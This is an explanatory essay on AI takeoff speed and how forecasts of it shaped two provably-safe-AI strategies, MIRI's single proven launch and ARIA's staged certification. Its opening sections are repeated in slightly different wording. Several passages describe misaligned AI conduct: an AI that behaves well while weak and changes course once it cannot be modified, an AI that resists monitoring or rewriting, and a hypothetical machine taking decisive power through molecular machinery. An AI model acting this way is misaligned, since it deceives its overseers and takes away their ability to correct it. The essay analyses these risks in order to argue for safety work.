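# How expectations about AI takeoff speed shaped two strategies for provably safe AI

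## What takeoff means and how the two strategies differ

Provably safe AI is the idea that the builders of a powerful AI system should have a mathematical proof that it will not do certain kinds of harm before they let it act. Two strategies have pursued this idea. The older one comes from the Singularity Institute, a small American research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its plan was for one careful project to build the first superintelligence, with a proof that the machine would keep its goals. The newer strategy, called guaranteed safe AI, is to certify AI systems for one practical domain at a time. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, supports this strategy.

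Part of the difference between the plans comes from expectations about *takeoff*, the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated its speed on a blog in 2008, and the debate has continued since, often between people who mean different things by "speed." They may mean how much calendar time the passage takes, whether AI capability rises suddenly above its earlier trend, or whether one project gets far ahead of all the others. A person can expect a fast takeoff in one of these senses but not in the others.

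### Calendar time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to far exceeding the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

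What people can do during a takeoff depends heavily on how long it lasts. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports Bostrom's view that over decades, governments could react and engineers could test machines as they gradually became more powerful. Nobody could do either in a takeoff of a few hours.

Ajeya Cotra observes in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to define precisely. Someone who calls a fairly weak system "human-level" will date the start of takeoff earlier, and so get a longer takeoff, even while predicting the same events. Cotra prefers to count how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in each calendar year after AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the view people usually call slow, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years, which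 Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff.

### Smooth progress can be fast

A takeoff can be short without any sudden jump in capability. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. A forecaster who knew the trend could predict every value, but a regulator who took three years to write a rule would still publish it after the measure had grown 512-fold.

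A jump is a departure from such a curve. Katja Grace, who studies past technological trends at the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. On the four-month curve, scores rise 8-fold in twelve months, so a new system that scores 8 times as high as the previous day's best is a jump of about one year.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives an example of fast progress without a jump. Generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural network that learns to produce images, made poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018, with each paper improving a little on the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses nuclear weapons as an example of a jump. A fission chain reaction needs many breakthroughs together, and a project that lacks just one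 of them has little of use. Much of the dispute about takeoff is over which example AI progress will resemble, especially once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who leans towards gradual progress, proposed a test in 2018 that needs no definition of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling falls within a four-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of the dispute.

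History contains few fast cases by this measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling in n years that had no earlier doubling within 4n years. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution did not qualify. Records from those early periods are sparse, so I put little weight on the two exceptions. The absence of any later one is better evidence.

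## What takeoff means and how the two strategies differ

Provably safe AI is the idea that the builders of a powerful AI system should prove mathematically that it will not do certain kinds of harm before they let it act. The older of two strategies for achieving this comes from the Singularity Institute, a small American research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its plan was for one careful project to build the first superintelligence, with a proof that the machine would keep its goals. The newer strategy, called guaranteed safe AI, has support from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. It aims to certify AI systems for one practical domain at a time.

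Part of the difference between the two strategies comes from expectations about *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated its speed on a blog in 2008, and people have argued about it ever since, often using the word "speed" to mean different things. It can mean how much calendar time the transition takes, whether AI capability jumps above its earlier trend, or whether one project gets far ahead of all the others. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

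### Calendar time

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to go from a machine with roughly human-level intelligence to one that far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

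What people can do during a takeoff depends heavily on its speed. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of how the term is used, reports Bostrom's view that in a takeoff lasting decades, governments could react and engineers could test machines as they slowly became more powerful. Nobody could do either in a takeoff lasting a few hours.

Ajeya Cotra observes in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to pin down. Someone who calls a fairly weak system "human-level" measures from an earlier point and so gets a longer takeoff, even while predicting the same events. She prefers to count how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in each calendar year after AI can do all the intellectual work of science. Even on the view usually called slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years,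 which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### Smooth progress can be fast

A takeoff can be short without containing any jump. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. It then follows the smooth curve 2^(t/4), with t in months, and grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. A forecaster who knew the trend could have predicted every value, but a regulator who took three years to write a rule would still publish it after the 512-fold increase.

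A jump is a departure from such a curve. Katja Grace, who studies past technological trends at the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. On the four-month curve, an 8-fold gain normally takes twelve months, so a new system that scores 8 times as high as the best system of the day before is a jump of about one year.

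*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives an example of fast progress without a jump. Generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural network that learns to produce images, made poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018, with each paper improving a little on the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives nuclear weapons as an example of a jump. A fission chain reaction needs many breakthroughs together, and a project that lacks one of them may have only some mostly useless metal. Much of the dispute about takeoff is over which of these examples AI progress will resemble, especially once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

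### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who leans towards gradual progress, proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't require defining intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over a four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. The intervals must not overlap, because any one-year doubling falls within a four-year one and every takeoff would count as slow. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

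History contains few fast cases by this measure. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output since prehistory for doublings in n years that were not preceded by a doubling within 4n years. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution did not qualify. Records from before 3000 BC are sparse, so the two exceptions are weak evidence.

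A takeoff can count as slow and still look very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple case in which AI labour fully replaces human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 2 units (one human, one AI) to 4 (one human, three AI). Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that level, so the total was barely more than 1 unit. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make it a full doubling. This takeoff counts as slow, although AI output grows from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years.

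If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and world output has not come close to doubling in the previous four years. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, even though the curve of AI output is exactly as smooth as in the first case. The test measures how steep growth is, and only indirectly indicates whether there was a sudden jump.

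When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the test in writing, Yudkowsky objected that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that regulation would keep most of the weaker AI systems out of the economy, so AI that could drive cars or design vaccines in an hour might barely affect the statistics. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. If he is right about regulation, output is a poor warning signal even if the underlying technology improves smoothly.

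### Whether one project pulls ahead

In a *local takeoff*, one project pulls far ahead of all others. In the extreme case, the leader gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A jump makes this likely because some project has to make the jump first, but it can also happen without one. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of rifles, which improved slightly each decade but still gave the countries that could manufacture them a large advantage over those that could not.

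Faster growth also makes a lead of a given length a bigger advantage. If capability doubles every two years, a project six months ahead of its rivals is about 1.2 times as capable as they are (2^0.25). If capability doubles every four months, the same lead makes it about 2.8 times as capable (2^1.5). But progress could speed up everywhere at once, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes, and then no project would pull ahead of the others.

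The same work, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, gives an interpretation of the main disputants' public positions. Its column on jumps excludes those that come from AI improving itself.

| | Economic growth once human-level AI has matured | Jump around human level | Power spread over many AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Yes | No |
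| Christiano | Ever faster, with complete doublings of around a year on the way | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Doubles in weeks to months | No | Yes |
| Sceptic | Doubles in years or longer | No | Yes |

Hanson's row most often causes confusion. He expects an economy that doubles every few months, which is fast, but people classify his view as "slow takeoff" because he rejects the idea of a single project racing ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo combines the answers in another way. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* describes him as expecting no jump but thinking that one project can get massively ahead.

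A *sudden takeoff* is both fast in calendar time and a sharp break from the earlier trend. The older terms "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" usually also imply that it is local. In a *gradual takeoff*, each capability follows slightly weaker versions that have been in use long enough for people to learn from them. Some possible futures fit neither description. If capability doubled smoothly every four months, there would be no break from the trend, but each generation of systems might be obsolete before anyone had learned much from it.

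### The two strategies

The older plan is the *build-first strategy*. Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute wanted the first superintelligence to be a *Friendly AI*, his name for one whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it rewrites itself. They planned to prove its *goal stability*, meaning that it would keep its goals through every change it made to itself. The proof would not show that the goals were good to begin with, so the designers had to ensure that by other means. They needed the proof before launch, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not allow anyone to correct it. The project would then switch on a single general system, powerful enough to shape whatever came after it.

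The newer plan is the *staged strategy*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out its technical framework. David Dalrymple worked at ARIA, and his co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each deployment first requires a proof that the AI system meets a written safety requirement in the setting where it will work, for instance that a controller never overloads an electricity grid. The strategy therefore needs many proofs, but each covers much less than a proof about a superintelligence would. ARIA uses the term *gatekeeper* for the workflow that lets an AI system act only after someone has checked such a proof. Certified systems go into use in one domain after another, while governments and companies make infrastructure better able to withstand hostile or faulty AI.

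### What a proof about a machine covers

Both strategies rely on proofs about machines, and such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. For example, a factory robot's arm must never enter a marked zone while a person stands there. Engineers model how far the arm moves for each command, how soon the sensor registers a person, and how fast a person can walk. They can then prove that the arm stays out of the occupied zone in every sequence of events the model allows. If a worn bearing lets the arm swing further than the model allows, the proof is still valid, but the arm may hit someone.

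Dalrymple and colleagues make this dependence part of their definition. Their guarantee, which may be a strict proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, holds relative to a *world model*, a mathematical account of how the system affects its environment. Without one, a proof can cover only which outputs the system gives for which inputs, not whether those outputs cause harm. They ask that the model include every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects.

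Suppose harm within the bounds of the model has a probability of at most ε, and events have a probability δ of going outside those bounds. The probability of harm in the real world is then at most ε + δ. Even if a proof lowers ε to one in a million, a δ of one in a hundred keeps the overall bound at about one in a hundred, and only better knowledge of the world can lower it.

A proof of goal stability has the same limit. It assumes that the chips execute the program as written, and if the goal is about human welfare, somebody, or the machine itself, has to model the world it refers to.

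### Other reasons behind each strategy

The expected speed of takeoff is one of several reasons behind each strategy. An AI with bad goals has a motive to behave well while it is weak and stop once people can no longer modify it, so good test results could mislead its developers at any speed of takeoff. A machine that rewrites itself many times can also lose its goals as small errors accumulate, whether the rewriting takes a week or a decade. Someone who expected a gradual takeoff could want a proof of goal stability for either reason.

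Judging by its documents, the staged strategy was shaped even less by expectations about takeoff. Dalrymple and colleagues open with arguments that don't depend on how fast AI improves. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification, and they argue that AI systems in equally critical roles should meet standards at least as strict. They doubt that testing is enough to meet those standards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

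The demand for a proof at every stage comes from distrust of testing. An expectation of gradual progress does not lead to proofs by itself, and *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* draws a quite different lesson from it, that developers can notice faulty systems in use, shut them down and deal with problems as they come up. Gradual progress does support the plan's other half, the belief that there will be time to finish one domain before going on to the next, though this link is an inference from how the plan is structured.

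## Why a sudden takeoff was expected

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Most later arguments for a sudden takeoff build on this idea of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next easier or quicker.

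Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. A machine might design a slightly better successor and then find the next improvement so much harder that progress slows to a halt. Yudkowsky (2013) addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its abilities to get more computing power, faster processing or better algorithms, and any of these would help it find further gains. How far the process goes depends on how much ability the AI gains from each round, which Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

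He introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to k new ones, so the reaction would die down if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all of them had emerged immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

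Yudkowsky then described three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", improvements soon yield less than the effort put into them. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and progress in AI still comes mostly from that economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence explosion", in which a single system quickly uses its gains to improve itself further, for instance by rewriting its software or renting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

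### The growth equation

A simple equation shows what these futures disagree about. Let I be the intelligence of an AI system that does its own research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c·I^p

The constant c sets the initial pace, and p sets how the pace changes as the system improves. If I rises by 1 per cent, the rate of improvement rises by about p per cent.

Two opposing effects determine p. A more intelligent system does more research, but it may already have used up the easy improvements. If doubling a system's intelligence doubles the research it does, and further gains get no harder, p is 1. If each doubling also makes further gains about 40 per cent harder, p is 0.5. If doubling its intelligence nearly triples the research it does, and further gains get no harder, p is 1.5.

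If I starts at 1 and c = 0.5 a year, then after t years I equals (1 + t/4)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/2) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for p = 1.5.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When p is 1, intelligence doubles every 1.4 years. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When p is 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. No real machine could complete that series, because it would eventually reach physical limits and p would fall. The practical question is how intelligent the machine would be by then.

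The three curves have the same starting point and the same c, so the dispute about the intelligence explosion is largely about p. The curves are hard to tell apart at first, and after one year the highest is only about 14 per cent above the lowest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. In the growth equation, a steady doubling every four months corresponds to p = 1 and a c of about 2.1 a year.

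### Yudkowsky's evidence

Yudkowsky had no direct measurement of p, so he looked for signs of diminishing returns in the evolution of the human brain. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that roughly steady pressure from natural selection had kept producing substantial gains in intelligence. If steady outside pressure could do that, he argued, a mind that used its own growing intelligence to make itself smarter should improve much faster.

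This evidence looks weaker when put into the growth equation. Suppose that intelligence is proportional to the total optimising work done, and that a mind does this work at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Then p is 1 and growth is exponential. If intelligence instead rises with the square of the total work, p is 1.5. If it rises with the square root, p is zero and growth is linear. Yudkowsky read the record as linear or moderately better than linear, which puts p at 1 or somewhat above. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably strengthened over the period, which would mean that the later stages took more optimising work than their length suggests and that the true returns were lower.

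His case for a large c is stronger because evolution is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence was brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being worth the energy, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work on less energy. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admitted that we can learn almost nothing from this about the size of the returns. It does count against the view that each modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since humans did not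 need brains a hundred times as large as those of *Australopithecus*.

The argument from speed is easier to put into numbers. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and the endless series would finish within 36 months. If the researchers sped up continuously instead of once per doubling, computer speed would follow the growth equation with p = 2.

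Yudkowsky called this version naive and expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. Fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments, much as astronomers wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than equipment in most fields. He used chess as evidence for the importance of algorithms. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

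He also saw no reason for AI research to become abruptly harder just above the human level, because human brains did not evolve for science or programming. This makes it plausible that AI can go well beyond human ability, but it doesn't establish how quickly.

### Speed, jumps and leads

The feedback argument most directly supports the claim that takeoff will be fast, but even on speed it leaves a wide range. Yudkowsky thought that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take years, months, days or seconds.

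The feedback argument gives less support to a jump. In the table, the system with p = 1.5 improves by only about 1 per cent a day after three and a half years, so each day's best system is slightly better than the previous day's. Its growth does outpace the earlier trend, though. A forecaster who saw intelligence quadruple in the first two years and assumed the same growth rate would predict about 11 at three and a half years, but the actual value would be 64. Feedback with p above 1 can therefore produce a sudden takeoff without a literal jump.

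Yudkowsky also expected a threshold that would make takeoff more like a jump. He thought a self-improving system would either stall without human help, as every AI in 2013 did, or grow rapidly, with only a narrow range in between. A new algorithm might push a system past the threshold, and so might running an existing algorithm on much more hardware.

The expectation of a local takeoff also assumes that a project's improvements stay inside the project. If they do, a high p makes small leads grow. If two projects both follow the p = 1.5 curve, one a month behind the other, the leader is about 6 per cent more intelligent after one year, 36 per cent more intelligent after three and a half years, and 3.4 times as intelligent at 3.9 years, near the end of the curve. With p at 1, a one-month lead would always make the leader about 4 per cent more intelligent. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky argued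 that if one trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would be likely to find it in the same five seconds.

### Hanson's objection

In the 2008 debate, Hanson objected mainly to this last assumption. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its inventions to itself and uses each new tool to make better ones, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

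Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool requires "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

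Hanson then listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. A lead tends to be larger when a product depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones. It shrinks when rivals share standards and can easily learn about each other's work. He thought the inventors of farming and industry had gained a smaller advantage than earlier winners in the history of life, mainly because information had become much harder to contain.

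Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software helped the team but did not improve its members' brains, and every invention in history has come from brains of essentially the same design. He preferred to compare AI with the early ancestors of humans, whose genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees and left them further behind. If AI projects used very different designs and kept their methods secret, improvements might spread between them just as poorly.

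By 2013 a takeoff spread across many systems seemed less unthinkable to him. He wrote that Hanson's argument had contributed to this change, along with the faster progress in computer chess once programmers began to share their code. He still leaned towards a local takeoff.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Hanson distrusted new theories about unfamiliar events and relied on past changes in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. He used these precedents to forecast a world economy that doubles within weeks or months. Yudkowsky answered that people choose different precedents and so get different forecasts, and that old growth curves depended on human researchers whom AI would replace.

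### Christiano's objection

Christiano disputed the jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, without assuming that p is below 1. He argued that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make than the invention itself. If many people want the invention and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will normally build the worse version first. The same should hold for self-improvement, so the world would have AI that is mediocre at improving AI before it had AI that is excellent at it. Progress would speed up as human researchers did a shrinking share of the work.

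The obvious counterexample to gradual progress is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, since a fairly small change in brain design separated a species that makes simple tools from one that went to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so there was no reason to expect steady progress in either. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they should find most of the intermediate systems worth selling.

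Yudkowsky's nuclear example, however, suggests that a slightly worse version of a technology gives useful warning only to people who understand what the next small improvement will do. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The 56-layer pile was a slightly worse version of the 57-layer one and came first, but anyone who watched only its neutron level would have seen it level off every time.

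Crossing a threshold is not enough to make growth sudden, though. If p rises only to 1.05 in the growth equation, I is 8.2 after four years, compared with 7.4 at p = 1, and growth becomes unlimited only 40 years from the start. Growth becomes explosive soon after the crossing only if p quickly rises well above 1 or c is already large. Christiano's argument suggests that p would rise gradually as AI takes over more of the research. But the argument is based on ordinary inventions, and one missing component could still hold back an otherwise capable system until someone adds it.

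### Estimates from current AI research

Researchers can now estimate the feedback from real AI development. Much of their work concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in 2025 for the research group Forethought. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), historical estimates, including Eth and Davidson's, indicate that advances in algorithms do not by themselves make later advances easy enough to accelerate progress. Progress would accelerate only if better algorithms also produced more capable AI, which then did more of the research.

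A fixed supply of computing power may weaken this additional loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. In their baseline model, thinking replaces computing power easily, and a software explosion could go ahead. Their second model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems. In that model, extra thinking can hardly replace computing power at all, and a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu had too little data to settle which model is right.

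Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, add up the strengths of the loops. The total corresponds to p in the growth equation. If human labour and computing power are held constant, progress slows when the total is below 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when it is exactly 1, and accelerates when it is above 1.

To see how close AI research is to that threshold, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling every year, so 1 per cent more effort has produced about 1 per cent more efficiency. One additional point on the index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. The process therefore sustains itself only if each new point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, the increase needed to gain the next one.

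The best available evidence suggests that the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped its engineers at all. Engineers Anthropic surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises total research output by less than it raises the engineers' own. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

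This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. But if research effort has recently grown much faster than that, which they consider likely, the threshold rises.

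An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. A fourfold gain could come from increases of about 3.4 per cent per point over the first eight points and 15 per cent per point over the last eight, which would put the newest models at the threshold already. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the feedback is strengthening. One sign they cite is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

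Even feedback that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. The total computing power needed falls by nearly half, and further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a widespread impression among researchers that AI agents working on their own have so far found only the easiest improvements. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so better ideas might not be useful until more chips are available.

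Acceleration could also stay limited to narrow abilities. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code, but more slowly at the broader work the economy depends on. The feedback loop needs only the abilities useful for AI research, so p could be above 1 for those abilities while world output still grew at an ordinary pace.

In a 2026 note for METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, Whitfill and Cunningham did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their calculation, which estimates whether progress will speed up, a very loose first draft. Hanson's objection depends on how quickly one company's improvements reach its rivals, which the calculation does not measure.

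## From sudden takeoff to a single proven launch

Yudkowsky and his colleagues arrived at the build-first strategy by combining the expectation of a sudden takeoff, which was not enough on its own to determine what to build, with further assumptions. They set these out in three texts over about ten years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a design for a benevolent AI at nearly book length. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is the fullest statement of the strategy, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 as a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the Singularity Institute's short summary of the strategy.

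None of these texts lists the steps of the argument in order. Together they rely on six assumptions, only some of which depend on how takeoff goes.

| Assumption | Does it need a sudden takeoff? | Does it need a local takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has time to correct the system during takeoff | Yes | No |
| The first project gains a decisive strategic advantage | No, though suddenness makes it likelier | Yes |
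| The system rewrites itself many times | No | No |
| Tests before takeoff cannot settle how the system behaves afterwards | No | No |
| A proof of goal stability can be ready first | No, and suddenness makes it harder | No |
| A small project can act where a mass movement lacks the time | No, it depends on how soon AI arrives | Yes |

### No time for corrections

In 2001 Yudkowsky asked designers to assume that an AI would go from the start of takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours. People would have no time to find the faults in an early version and release a better one. The first version to surpass human ability therefore had to be free of errors that people could not undo later.

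He made this assumption because he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and because he thought designers should prepare for one even if it was unlikely. A cautious planner of a toll bridge would assume half the forecast traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the forecast when choosing the steel. Yudkowsky compared an AI that runs a traffic system and is responsible for a few million lives with one that could affect billions. Counting only lives, a 0.1 per cent chance of the more powerful AI would deserve as much attention as the certainty of the less powerful one.

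The bridge argument is a good argument about how to design an AI, since one that stays safe through a sudden takeoff should also stay safe through a slow one, but it doesn't show that anyone should build it. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem in the 2006 chapter, where he required that a strategy not leave the world worse off if no sharp jump in intelligence happened.

The chapter also warns programmers not to assume that they will be able to monitor the AI or rewrite it against its will, that a military threat will restrain it, or that they will keep control of a button that rewards it. These warnings apply at any takeoff speed once an AI is more capable than its programmers, but a sudden takeoff leaves very little time between the first sign of a fault and the point at which nobody can fix it.

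### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *local strategy* needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. A *majoritarian strategy* needs most of a large group to cooperate, such as most voters or most countries. A *unanimous strategy* fails if even one person or small group defects.

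He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but much easier than changing global politics. A political movement needs decades of work and much luck, and history books mostly leave out the movements that achieved nothing. Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to competitors.

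Ease alone does not make a local strategy sufficient, however. Yudkowsky's answer depends on what a single AI can do:

- If one badly designed AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, a majoritarian strategy can work. Most researchers would build safe systems, and these would contain the damage from the rest.
- If one bad AI can cause a catastrophe, but the first good AI can prevent anyone from building a bad one, a local strategy can work. One project has to succeed before anyone else launches.
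- If one bad AI can cause a catastrophe and no good AI can prevent it, only a unanimous strategy would help. Yudkowsky compared this case to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs comes up eventually.

He considered the middle case the most important to prepare for. He called it a *first-mover effect*, meaning that the future depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of ability. He again cited humans' lead over chimpanzees as a precedent. That lead supports a local takeoff better than a sudden one, because early humans took many thousands of years to pull ahead.

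To show how a machine could gain such power quickly, Yudkowsky imagined one that thinks a million times as fast as a person, completing a year of thinking every 31 seconds. In his story, the machine solves the problem of how proteins fold, uses proteins to build simple molecular machinery, and about a week later, after roughly 19,000 years' worth of thinking, has the means to rearrange matter on a large scale. He presented the story as his own invention and warned that every added detail makes a story less likely. Still, it shows why he expected the lead to become decisive, since a machine that no longer had to wait for people to do physical work could carry out its plans at its own speed.

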